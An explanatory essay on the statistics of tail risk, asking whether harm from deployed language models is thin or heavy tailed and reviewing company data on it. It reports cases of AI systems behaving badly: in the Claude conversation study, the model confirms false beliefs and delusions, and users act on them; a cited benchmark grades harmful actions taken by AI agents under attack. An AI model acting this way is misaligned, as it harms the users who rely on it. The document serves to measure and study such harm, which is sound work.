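# Is Harm per Interaction with Deployed Language Models Thin or Heavy Tailed?

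## What does it mean for harm to be thin or heavy tailed?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that carry out tasks for users. People have billions of interactions with deployed models. An interaction is one conversation or one agent task. Most interactions hurt nobody, but in some, a model helps a fraudster write to a pensioner, gets a drug dose wrong, or deletes files that a business needed. We can ask how often this happens, and also how the harm is divided among the interactions that cause it, including whether a handful of them account for most of the total. Statisticians treat the second question as one about the tail of a distribution.

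The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually can't attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks account for a small share of all the deaths and injuries from shark attacks. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few enormous fires may destroy more forest than all the others together, and a guess about the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A chat with a language model seems more like a shark attack, since it usually involves one person, while an agent with access to a company's systems seems more like a fire. The analogy doesn't settle whether harm is thin or heavy tailed, and we need some definitions to say what would.

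### Three shapes of tail

The distribution of harm per interaction describes how often interactions do each amount of harm, and its tail is the part that holds the largest amounts. The exceedance curve shows the tail most clearly. For every amount x, it gives the chance that an interaction does more than x harm. "Thin" and "heavy" describe how fast this curve falls as x grows.

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines heavy tails by comparison with the exponential distribution, whose exceedance curve (the chance of exceeding x) drops by the same factor with every equal step in x. A distribution is heavy tailed if its exceedance curve falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Formally, for every μ above zero, the ratio of the chance of exceeding x to e^(−μx) grows without bound. A distribution is thin tailed if its curve falls at least as fast as some exponential,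 so the exponential itself is thin tailed. Nair and colleagues warn that definitions vary between fields, and "fat", "long" and "subexponential" are also used as near-synonyms for "heavy".

The exponential distribution marks the boundary between thin and heavy tails. The power law is the best-known heavy-tailed distribution. Its chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The lognormal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, has a heavier tail than any exponential and a lighter tail than any power law.

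If harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one unit, harms that exceed ten units average eleven. Under a power law with α = 1.5, the average is three times the threshold, so harms that exceed ten units average thirty and harms that exceed a thousand average three thousand.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates a heavy tail by supposing that American heights followed a power law with roughly the true average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Some 180 million would be only 17 centimetres tall. This short majority matters as much as the giant, because anyone who measured a few people at random would conclude that everyone was short.

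The tail index α also determines how reliable averages are. A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1 and a finite variance only if α is above 2 (*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020). If the mean harm is infinite, the average of any list of recorded losses is still finite, but it varies enormously from one sample to the next and is no guide to the next sample's average, as Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Even when the mean is finite, estimating it precisely can take a very large sample.

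Newman and Clauset and colleagues use α for the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of each value. That exponent is one larger than the tail index, so Clauset and colleagues' figure of 2.38 for deaths in terrorist attacks corresponds to a tail index of 1.38.

When a real quantity follows a power law, it usually does so only above some minimum, and it often stops doing so at the largest values. Newman mentions that the sizes of forest fires, the textbook's example of a long tail, could follow a power law with an exponential cut-off. Harm has a ceiling, if only because there is a limited amount of money to steal. Strictly speaking, any quantity with a ceiling is thin tailed, so it is more useful to ask what shape the distribution has over the range people care about, from a nuisance to a catastrophe.

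### How much the worst 1% holds

The top share is the fraction of all harm that comes from the most harmful given fraction of cases. For a power law it takes two lines of algebra, which Newman works through for wealth. If m is the smallest value, the fraction of cases above x is p = (x/m)^(−α). Those cases hold a fraction (x/m)^(1 − α) of the total, provided α is above 1. Eliminating x gives

top share = p^(1 − 1/α).

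If harm follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α = 1.5, the worst 1% of cases account for 0.01^(1/3), or 21.5%, of all harm. At α = 1.1, they account for 66%. If harm is exponentially distributed, the worst fraction p of cases accounts for p × (1 + ln(1/p)) of all harm, so the worst 1% account for about 5.6%.

A heavy tail does not guarantee that a few cases hold most of the harm. Under a power law with α = 3, the worst 1% of cases hold only 4.6% of the total, less than under the exponential. The heavy tail makes a difference further out, where the worst one in a million hold 0.01% of the total, against 0.0015% for the exponential. Under a power law, a few cases hold most of the harm only when α is not far above 1.

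The popular 80/20 rule says that a fifth of causes produce four fifths of effects, but such a split, even when measured perfectly, doesn't show how much the extreme cases matter. Press (2025), in *Pareto's Doubtful 80/20 Rule*, calculates that a power law obeys the rule when α is about 1.16, and a lognormal obeys it when σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is about 1.68. The worst 1% of cases account for 53% of the total under that power law and 26% under that lognormal, while the worst 0.1% account for 38% and 8%. Determining how much the extreme cases matter requires statistical tests on the tail itself.

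### Rarity is not severity

All of these calculations assume that every case does some harm. With language models most cases do none, and this invites a mistake.

Harm can look heavy tailed just because it is rare. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 1,000 do exactly one unit of harm each and the rest do none. Then 0.1% of conversations cause 100% of the harm. But severity, meaning how much harm a conversation does given that it does some, has no tail, because it is the same every time.

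Criminologists have run into the same problem, because rare crimes can look concentrated even when they aren't. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, simulated populations in which every person faced the same risk of crime, then applied the usual measures of concentration. When crime was rare enough, the "top 10% of victims" suffered all of it. In The Hague, for example, police registered 430 sexual offences between 2007 and 2009, in a city with 14,375 street segments. Even if every offence had happened on a different segment, 3% of the segments would have contained them all, so the "top 5%" of segments would account for 100% of the offences however they were distributed.

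Now keep the same 1,000 harmful conversations and let their severity vary. The power laws in the table start at one unit of harm.

| Severity of the 1,000 harmful conversations | Expected total harm | Share held by the worst 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one unit each | 1,000 units | 1% |
| Exponential, averaging one unit | 1,000 units | 5.6% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3,000 units | 21.5% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 11,000 units | 66% |

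Anyone who counted harmful conversations would get 0.1% in every row. In the last row the total is eleven times as large as in the first, and ten conversations out of a million account for two thirds of it. Yet the median harmful conversation there does less than two units of harm, so a reviewer who read a few of them would probably notice nothing unusual. (These are properties of the distribution as a whole. In any one batch of 1,000, the total and the top share would both swing widely at α = 1.1, and would more often than not come out lower.)

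Prieto Curiel would object to part of this. He thinks it is a mistake to discard the units with no crime and study only the rest, and compares it to declaring South Africa equal after looking at its richest tenth. He is right if we want to measure how unevenly risk falls across all conversations, since that includes the harmless ones. Measures of severity leave them out on purpose. It is useful to know both how often harm occurs and how it varies when it does, but neither is enough to tell whether the 1,000 conversations were predictable. Some users or prompts may carry far more risk than others, or the harm may have fallen almost at random, as in the simulated cities. To find out, we have to compare the observed pattern with what chance alone would produce.

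### Likelihood, severity and realised harm

Researchers who study language models use risk terms for three quantities: how likely a prompt is to draw a bad output, how bad that output is, and how much harm follows in the world. One of these can be high while another is low.

A model can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore proposes sampling many outputs per prompt and recording the fraction that show an unwanted behaviour, called the prompt's elicitation probability. Many prompts had small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, below 1%. The paper focuses on the upper tail of the distribution of these probabilities across prompts, since much of the risk in deployment often comes from the largest ones. For instance, the 99.99th percentile indicates how high the probabilities might get among 10,000 prompts.

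"Tail" can also refer to how likely an output is. One prompt may produce a mild insult every time, while another produces workable instructions for a poison once in a million attempts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses "tail" in this sense, for the chance of a rare, catastrophic output. Under this usage, a model can have a tail risk even if all its catastrophes would be equally bad.

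The severity of an output needs its own measurement. Tests of an AI agent's resistance to attack usually score each attack yes or no and report a success rate. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades the worst action an agent takes in each episode, from level 0 upward. Three of the four models it tested stayed at level 0 throughout. For the fourth, GPT-4o mini, the yes/no success rate was 48%, while the grades put 8% of episodes at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 2% at level 6. With a filter on the agent's tools, the success rate fell to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 by another channel. The difference between the two ways of scoring is more useful than the percentages themselves, which may not hold elsewhere because they come from one test suite with one family of attacks and few cases at the high levels.

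Grades form an ordinal scale, so they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. Level 6 is worse than level 4, but the scale doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or ten thousand times as bad, and the weight of the tail depends on the size of these differences.

Harm can also mean what happens to someone. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls an event an "AI incident" if the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and an "AI hazard" if it is only potentially harmful. A fraudulent email is a hazard while it is an unsent draft and becomes an incident when somebody pays.

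The expected harm from a prompt is the number of times people send it, multiplied by its elicitation probability and by the average loss per bad output. Suppose people send a prompt ten million times and it produces a bad output once in 10,000. That makes 1,000 bad outputs, and if one in a hundred leads to a loss, there are ten losses. Those losses can differ greatly in size. The same fraudulent email might cost one recipient $50 and another a company's payroll. Realised harm can therefore be heavy tailed even when every output would get the same grade, which is a reason for caution about evidence that only measures outputs.

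### Messages, accounts and campaigns

The shape of a tail also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose each successful fraud message costs its victim between $50 and $150, with an average of $100. Each message belongs to a campaign, which consists of all the interactions one actor uses to pursue one harmful aim. Of these campaigns, 1,000 have one successful message each, 100 have ten each, ten have 100 each, and one has 1,000. Together, they have 4,000 successful messages and cause $400,000 in losses.

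The same losses are thin tailed when counted by message and heavy tailed when counted by campaign. No message caused a loss of more than $150, so the worst 1% of messages cannot account for more than 1.5% of the total. But a single operator caused a quarter of the losses, and the worst 11 of the 1,111 campaigns, about 1%, caused half. The number of campaigns of at least a given size falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in size, as in a power law with α = 1.

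The theorem behind this comes from insurance mathematics. In *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, Robert and Segers study the total of a random number of claims. If the number of claims has a heavier tail than the size of each claim, then under certain conditions the tail of the total is approximately what it would be if every claim were of average size. This can happen even when individual claims are capped, as in earthquake insurance, where one event can trigger a very large number of claims. If claim sizes have the heavier tail, a very large total most likely comes from one very large claim, according to an older result they cite. A campaign can therefore do extreme harm through one disastrous interaction or through a great many ordinary ones, and a filter that looks for disastrous interactions will miss the ordinary ones.

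If harm is counted by account, how concentrated it looks depends on how operators divide their messages among accounts. Suppose that in the invented fraud nobody sends more than five successful messages from one account. The 4,000 messages then come from 1,600 accounts, and the worst 1% of accounts cause about 2% of the losses. A company that reviewed and banned accounts one at a time would see many small offenders and might never learn that 200 of the accounts belonged to the same person.

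## How could data tell a thin tail from a heavy one?

Suppose a researcher has decided what to count as a case and has a list of losses in dollars. To find out what kind of tail the losses have, the researcher would usually draw two plots, estimate the tail index α from the largest losses, and then check whether other distributions fit as well as a power law does. Stopping after any one of these steps can lead to a badly wrong answer.

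### Two plots

The exceedance curve is easiest to read on logarithmic axes, where each gridline is ten times the last. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential bends downwards more and more steeply. A lognormal also bends downwards, but the bend is hard to see if the distribution is wide enough.

A small sample can look straight on a log-log plot even if it doesn't come from a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three curves looked roughly straight. Estimating α from the slope can also give the wrong value. When they drew 10,000 values from power laws with a true tail index of 1.5 and fitted straight lines to the histograms, they got tail indices between 0.19 and 0.5. Those estimates imply an infinite mean, but the true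 mean was finite.

The other plot shows the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above a threshold exceed it. As the threshold rises, the mean excess stays constant for an exponential and climbs in a straight line with slope 1/(α − 1) for a power law. For a lognormal it also climbs, but the curve gradually flattens.

Four losses of 100, 50, 20 and 10 have a mean excess of 40 over a threshold of 5, 47 over a threshold of 10 and 55 over a threshold of 20. This rise looks like a heavy tail. The mean excess then falls to 50 over a threshold of 50, but only one loss is left above that threshold. Analysts usually ignore the last five to ten points of a mean excess plot because each is an average of so few losses.

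The mean excess plot is least reliable for the heaviest tails. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, proved that it converges to a straight line if α is above 1. If α is 1 or below, the mean may not exist and the plot converges to a random curve, so two samples from the same distribution can give quite different plots. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes an alternative that doesn't require a finite mean.

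Even together, the two plots can mislead. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) plots 500 values from a lognormal with σ = 1, then zooms in on the 118 values above 2. Both plots then look as they should for a power law. In the paper's simulations, it takes more than 10,000 observations on average to see clearly that the lognormal's mean excess is a curve and not a line.

### The Hill estimator

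A better way to estimate α is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that would have made the observed losses most probable. For a power law above a threshold u, this leads to a short formula, the Hill estimator. Divide each of the n losses above u by u, take the natural logarithms, and add them up. Then

α = n / (sum of the logarithms),

with a standard error of about α/√n.

With a threshold of 5, the losses of 100, 50, 20 and 10 are 20, 10, 4 and 2 times the threshold. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 3.00, 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69, which add up to 7.38. So α is 4/7.38, or about 0.54, with a standard error of 0.27. Without the largest loss, α is 3/4.38, or about 0.68.

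The estimate is unstable because four observations are far too few and one of them, the loss of 100, supplied 41% of the sum. That doesn't mean the loss was a mistake. The two estimates are well within a standard error of each other, and two standard errors above 0.54 is 1.08, so the data can't even rule out a finite mean. Dropping the largest loss as an outlier isn't a neutral precaution, because with this formula it never lowers α and nearly always raises it, which makes the tail look thinner.

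Raising the threshold has a similar effect here:

| Threshold | Losses above it | Estimate of α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100, 50, 20, 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100, 50, 20 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 100, 50 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

A graph of such estimates is called a Hill plot, and the usual advice is to look for a stretch where it levels off. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, call this "notoriously difficult" because the plot wanders like a random walk. A threshold that is too high leaves few losses and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too low includes ordinary losses that bias it. They review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and suggest keeping at least 20 or so observations above it.

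Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fit a power law above each candidate threshold and measure the widest gap between the fitted curve and the data. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. This worked well in their simulations when about 1,000 observations lay in the power-law part. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) later found that, in two of its simulations, the typical error in α was about 30% larger with this rule than with the best possible threshold.

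If the threshold is known, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman think that about 50 losses are enough to estimate α reliably. That may be too few to show how concentrated harm is. If 50 losses give an estimate of 1.3, two standard errors either side run from 0.93 to 1.67. At 1.67 the worst 1% of cases account for 16% of all harm, and at 0.93 the mean is infinite. With 1,000 losses and the same estimate, the range narrows to between 1.22 and 1.38, and the worst 1% account for between 28% and 44% of all harm.

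Published exponents are also easy to misread because conventions differ. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman use the density's exponent, α + 1, so their formula would give 1.54 for the four losses above. Their figures of 1.7 for wars and 2.3 for electrical blackouts correspond to tail indices of 0.7 and 1.3. Other authors report ξ, which is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

A more basic problem is that the Hill estimator assumes a power law and returns a positive α for any list of losses. Exponential losses, for example, have a thin tail, but if their mean is $1, a large sample gives an α of about 1.7 above a threshold of $1, which would suggest a heavy tail. The estimate rises to 3.8 above $3 and 5.9 above $5. If α keeps rising with the threshold, the tail may not be a power law.

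Belzile and Davison concentrate on the generalized Pareto distribution, which can fit either a thin or a heavy tail, so using it presupposes neither. Its shape parameter ξ is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. The estimate of ξ can depend a good deal on the method. For summer rainfall in Padova, one way of reading the Hill plot gave them a ξ of 0.29, or an α of about 3.4. Two models that attached a generalized Pareto tail to an ordinary distribution gave ξ values of 0.08 and 0.16, or α values of about 12 and 6.

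### Comparing the power law with its rivals

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman check whether a fitted power law is plausible by simulating thousands of datasets from it and refitting a power law to each one. They then count how often a simulated dataset lies further from its own fit than the real data lie from theirs. If this happens 10% of the time or less, they reject the power law.

A power law that passes may still have rivals that fit just as well, so they compare it with several others:

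- the exponential, which is thin tailed
- the lognormal
- the stretched exponential, whose exceedance curve is e^(−(x/d)^c) and which is heavy tailed if c is below 1
- a power law with a cut-off, which follows a power law over some range and then drops exponentially

The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one distribution than under the other. It also estimates how much this ratio would vary by chance, so the result can be "undecided".

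"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility check, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, gave convincing evidence for a power law over every alternative. The tests ruled out the exponential for 21 of the 24 datasets, but the lognormal for only one. So data can often show that a tail is heavier than exponential, but rarely that it follows a power law rather than a lognormal.

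Blackouts were among the three exceptions. Their estimated tail index of 1.3 suggests a very heavy tail, but the estimate came from 59 events, and the test couldn't rule out an exponential. The test did rule out an exponential for deaths in terrorist attacks, where the tail contained 547 events. Clauset and colleagues had also rejected the lognormal in their study of terrorism, using a goodness-of-fit test. But a likelihood ratio test on the same 9,101 deadly attacks couldn't distinguish the lognormal from the power law.

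Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The logarithmic plot looked straight, the mean excess rose, and the Hill plot suggested an infinite mean. Their final estimate of ξ was 1.62, which gives an α of about 0.62. But only about 25 epidemics lay above their threshold, and two standard errors either side of the ξ estimate allows an α from about 0.4 to 1.7.

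Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 death tolls. When he simulated 72 epidemics from it, he got much the same plots. His estimate of α was 0.344 above a threshold of 33,000 deaths. It kept growing as he raised the threshold, in both the real and the simulated data. The power law and the lognormal fitted the 21 largest epidemics about equally well, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. A lognormal always has a finite mean, so the data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite expected death toll. Nobody in this dispute thinks the tail is thin, though, since both distributions are heavy tailed.

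### Four obstacles

All these methods assume that the losses are a fair sample and are measured accurately. Data about harm from AI often don't meet these assumptions.

A severity scale with a top grade can hide a heavy tail. If the worst grade is 5, a loss of $1 million and a loss of $1 billion may both get a 5, and no test on the grades can recover the difference. A bounded score will also look thin tailed, because its mean excess must shrink to zero as the threshold approaches the top grade. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), for instance, uses ratings of AI incidents from 0 to 5 and treats them as ordinal.

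Giving each grade a numerical weight doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of weights determines how heavy the tail looks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries this approach while calling for validated severity scales. If 900 incidents are mild, 90 moderate and 10 severe, the severe incidents account for 2.7% of all harm with weights of 1, 2 and 3, 36% with weights of 1, 10 and 100, and 91% with weights of 1, 100 and 10,000.

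A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually misses the rarest and largest events, so its average is usually too low. The worst epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed fewer than 150 million people, but the maximum possible toll is the population of the world. They estimate that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, while the average in the record is 13.9 million. Their estimate is higher because it includes epidemics that their fitted curve allows but that haven't happened yet. That estimate depends on the curve, which Corral disputes.

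A longer record may not help if the people who would cause the worst events are largely missing from it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about cyberattacks. Most attackers want money and cause limited damage, while a few want to bring down systems that everybody relies on. In the paper's model, the extreme tail comes entirely from those few attackers, but analysts estimate it from a history produced almost entirely by the rest.

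Loss records drawn from the news overrepresent large losses, because journalists are more likely to report them. Suppose the true tail index is 1.5 and the chance of a report grows with the square root of the loss, so that the news covers every $1 million loss, one in ten losses of $10,000 and one in a hundred losses of $100. Below $1 million, the reported losses will follow a power law with an index of about 1, since the square root takes 0.5 off the exponent. The true slope only appears above $1 million, where there are few cases. This sort of filter can make a heavy tail look heavier, but it can't turn an exponential into a power law, because an exponential falls faster than any power of the loss can rise.

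Missing small cases can also bend the curve. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that a catalogue of 956 data breaches followed a power law only above about 70,000 stolen identities. They attribute the shortfall below that size to gaps in the catalogue, which had no record of the very many thefts from home computers. A reasonable remedy is to fit only the cases above the size at which the record becomes complete. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) instead estimates the number of missing cases from the curve's departures from a pure power law. This is riskier because it works only if the true distribution is a power law, which is in doubt.

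Reported losses also tend to be round numbers. *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) shows that rounding and other measurement errors bias both exponent estimates and tests of fit.

A mixture of thin-tailed harms can look heavy tailed. Suppose there are four kinds of harm, each with exponentially distributed losses. They average $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and make up 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of cases. Then 42% of all losses exceed $100, 4.2% exceed $1,000, 0.42% exceed $10,000 and 0.037% exceed $100,000, which is very close to a power law with α = 1. The resemblance ends above $100,000, the average for the largest kind of harm. Only one loss in 22 million exceeds $1 million, compared with one in 27,000 if the power law continued.

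With a continuous range of kinds, the mixture can be a power law and not just look like one. *Parameter variability can produce heavy tails* (2025) cites the standard result that exponentials whose rates follow a gamma distribution combine into a shifted Pareto. Conversely, *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) uses the shape of insurance losses to estimate how varied the underlying risks are. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) shows that power laws with different exponents can also look like a single one when mixed. Harm in a mixture can still be concentrated in a few cases. In the example, the rarest kind makes up 0.1% of the cases and causes 27% of the harm. But it would be a mistake to extend the line past $100,000, or to assume that a case of fraud and a case of bad medical advice come from the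 same tail. Researchers should test each kind of harm separately where they have enough cases.

### The dataset that would settle the question

The core of the dataset would be a random sample of all interactions, including the great majority that hurt nobody. Random sampling avoids the bias toward newsworthy cases, but it requires a very large sample. If one interaction in 100,000 did harm, and only the worst tenth of those belonged to the tail, researchers would have to follow about a billion interactions to collect 1,000 tail losses.

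They could reduce this number by adding interactions that look risky, provided they know each interaction's chance of being sampled. If they follow one in ten of the risky interactions and one in 10,000 of the rest, each loss from a risky interaction counts ten times and each loss from the rest counts 10,000 times. The Hill estimator then becomes the sum of these weights divided by the weighted sum of the logarithms. Without recorded sampling probabilities, the added interactions would distort the tail as news reports do. Even with good records, a single large loss among the apparently safe interactions could change the estimate substantially, so the random sample of those interactions can't be too small.

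Researchers would then have to follow each interaction to an outcome in money, injury or lives. They should record these separately, because any exchange rate between dollars and deaths would partly determine the shape of the tail. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that every loss needs a stated unit and denominator, and that losses should be measured as the difference from what would have happened without the system. Some people would have fallen for the same scam anyway, and the difference is negative when an interaction prevents a loss. R-BED also advises against publishing any tail figure without a defensible loss distribution.

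Some losses will still be growing when the follow-up ends. Researchers should record these as minimum values, because treating them as final could make the tail look thinner than it is. Each entry should also identify the kind of harm and, if known, the campaign behind it, because harm can be thin tailed per message but heavy tailed per campaign.

If an exponential fitted each kind of harm about as well as any other distribution, and α kept climbing with the threshold, that would be good evidence for a thin tail. If the tests rejected the exponential and α stayed roughly constant while losses grew a hundredfold or more, the tail would be heavy, and α would show roughly how much of the harm comes from the worst cases. The dataset still couldn't include kinds of catastrophe that have never occurred. It would also be hard to assemble, because AI companies hold the conversations, while banks,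 insurers, hospitals and victims know about most of the losses.

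## What do AI companies' own records show about where harm is concentrated?

AI companies can see more of what people do with their models than anyone else, and some publish figures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has released ratings of a large random sample of conversations, counts of the accounts it bans, and case studies of campaigns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated how many users and messages show signs of a mental health crisis. These figures suggest that problems are concentrated in certain topics, among certain people and among a few operators. They include very little about how much anyone lost.

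### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

The closest thing so far to a random sample of interactions is a set of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched these for conversations that could weaken people's control over their own lives. In what they call reality distortion, the model encourages a false belief. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments over to the model, such as by asking who is wrong in a quarrel and accepting the answer. In action distortion, the user delegates decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

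Claude analyzed the conversations because they were private and too numerous for people to read. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

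These ratings measure what a conversation could lead to. If the potential was rated moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.48% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
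| Value judgment | 0.53% | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Action | 0.88% | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

(The percentages for moderate or severe potential are calculated from the paper's counts of 7,200, 7,883 and 13,172 conversations, on the assumption that these cover the whole sample.)

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in about one in 1,300 conversations. They note that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

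The sample contains roughly 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 6,060 with moderate potential. If a severe case does twice as much harm as a moderate one, severe cases account for 27% of the harm in these two groups. If it does ten times as much, they account for 65%, and if a hundred times as much, 95%. We can't determine from the ratings which of these ratios is closest to the truth.

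The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. The average over all topics must be between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how much the three kinds of distortion overlap. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were therefore four to nine times as likely as average to get such a rating.

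A topic with a high rate doesn't necessarily account for a large share of all cases, though. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations. If 0.5% of those had moderate or severe potential, software development would contribute as many cases as a topic with an 8% rate and 2.5% of the conversations.

Some users also seem to face much higher risks than others. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Distortion potential was more common when users were vulnerable, dependent on Claude or emotionally attached to it, or when they treated it as an authority. Attachment and deference to Claude had the strongest links with signs that a distortion had actually happened. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the same model rated both the user's state and the distortion from the same transcript, and a dramatic conversation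 could easily get high ratings for everything. Still, the differences between topics and between users are too large and orderly to look like chance, so severe potential is partly predictable even though it's rare.

The column of signs that a distortion happened comes closest to measuring realised harm. About 720 conversations showed signs of reality distortion, or one in ten of those with at least moderate potential for it. About 270 showed signs of action distortion, or one in fifty of those with at least moderate potential for it. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound because people who act on bad advice may never return to report it. In most of the reality distortion cases, the user still believed what Claude had confirmed.

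These cases vary widely in severity. Some users cancelled subscriptions, while others ended relationships or moved house. The summaries mention financial losses, legal trouble and damage to health, but give no amounts. The 0.048% figure counts every case equally, so we can't tell from it whether a few conversations account for most of the harm.

The ratings also contain errors. When Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with a human rater on 50 conversations, the two agreed exactly on 74% of 350 ratings and were within one level of each other on 96%. Even one-level errors could greatly inflate the count of severe cases, because moderate cases are several times as common. If the model had rated one in ten of the truly moderate conversations as severe and made no other mistakes, more than half of the conversations it rated severe would be moderate. The screening step lowers the count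 instead, since in a separate test it threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

The study also doesn't cover fraud, hacking or other deliberate misuse, because the screening removed malicious users. It treats each conversation separately, so ten troubling conversations could come from ten people or from one.

### How many people, and how many messages?

OpenAI's figures help with that last problem, because they count both people and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

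| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

We can use the two columns to check whether the messages cluster on certain people more than chance would predict. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week. A million users then send 20 million messages, and 2,000 of these show signs of psychosis or mania. If those 2,000 messages were spread randomly across users, almost every one would come from a different person. OpenAI's estimate implies that they come from only 700 people, who send about three each. The same calculation for emotional attachment gives 6,000 messages from 1,500 people, or four each.

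So the messages cluster, though not dramatically. This result depends on the assumed 20 messages per person. If people sent more, the clustering would be stronger, and if they sent only seven, there would be none for psychosis or mania. The suicide figures can't be compared this way because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. An average of three or four messages per person also doesn't show whether a few people send hundreds.

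Both columns describe the user's state, not ChatGPT's response. Someone who mentions suicide is counted the same way whether ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line or encourages suicide. To estimate harm from these figures, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and what happens to people when it does.

OpenAI estimated that a model update cut undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish how often such responses occurred in ordinary use before or after the update. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

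Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis and a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, there are about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI can correct for this if it knows the error rate well, but a small mistake in that rate would change the estimate a lot. Even clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

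Signs of risk can be scattered over many messages or sit inside conversations that otherwise look ordinary, so OpenAI has since tested summaries that carry safety-related context forward. Some of the severe conversations in the Claude study ran to 50 exchanges or more, and reality distortion usually grew as they went on. Harm that looks evenly spread across messages could also be concentrated among a few people.

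### Why bans don't count harms

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Anthropic bans accounts for violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service, or using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service, so the total is not a count of harmful users. A student in one of those countries could be banned even if theyused Claude only for homework.

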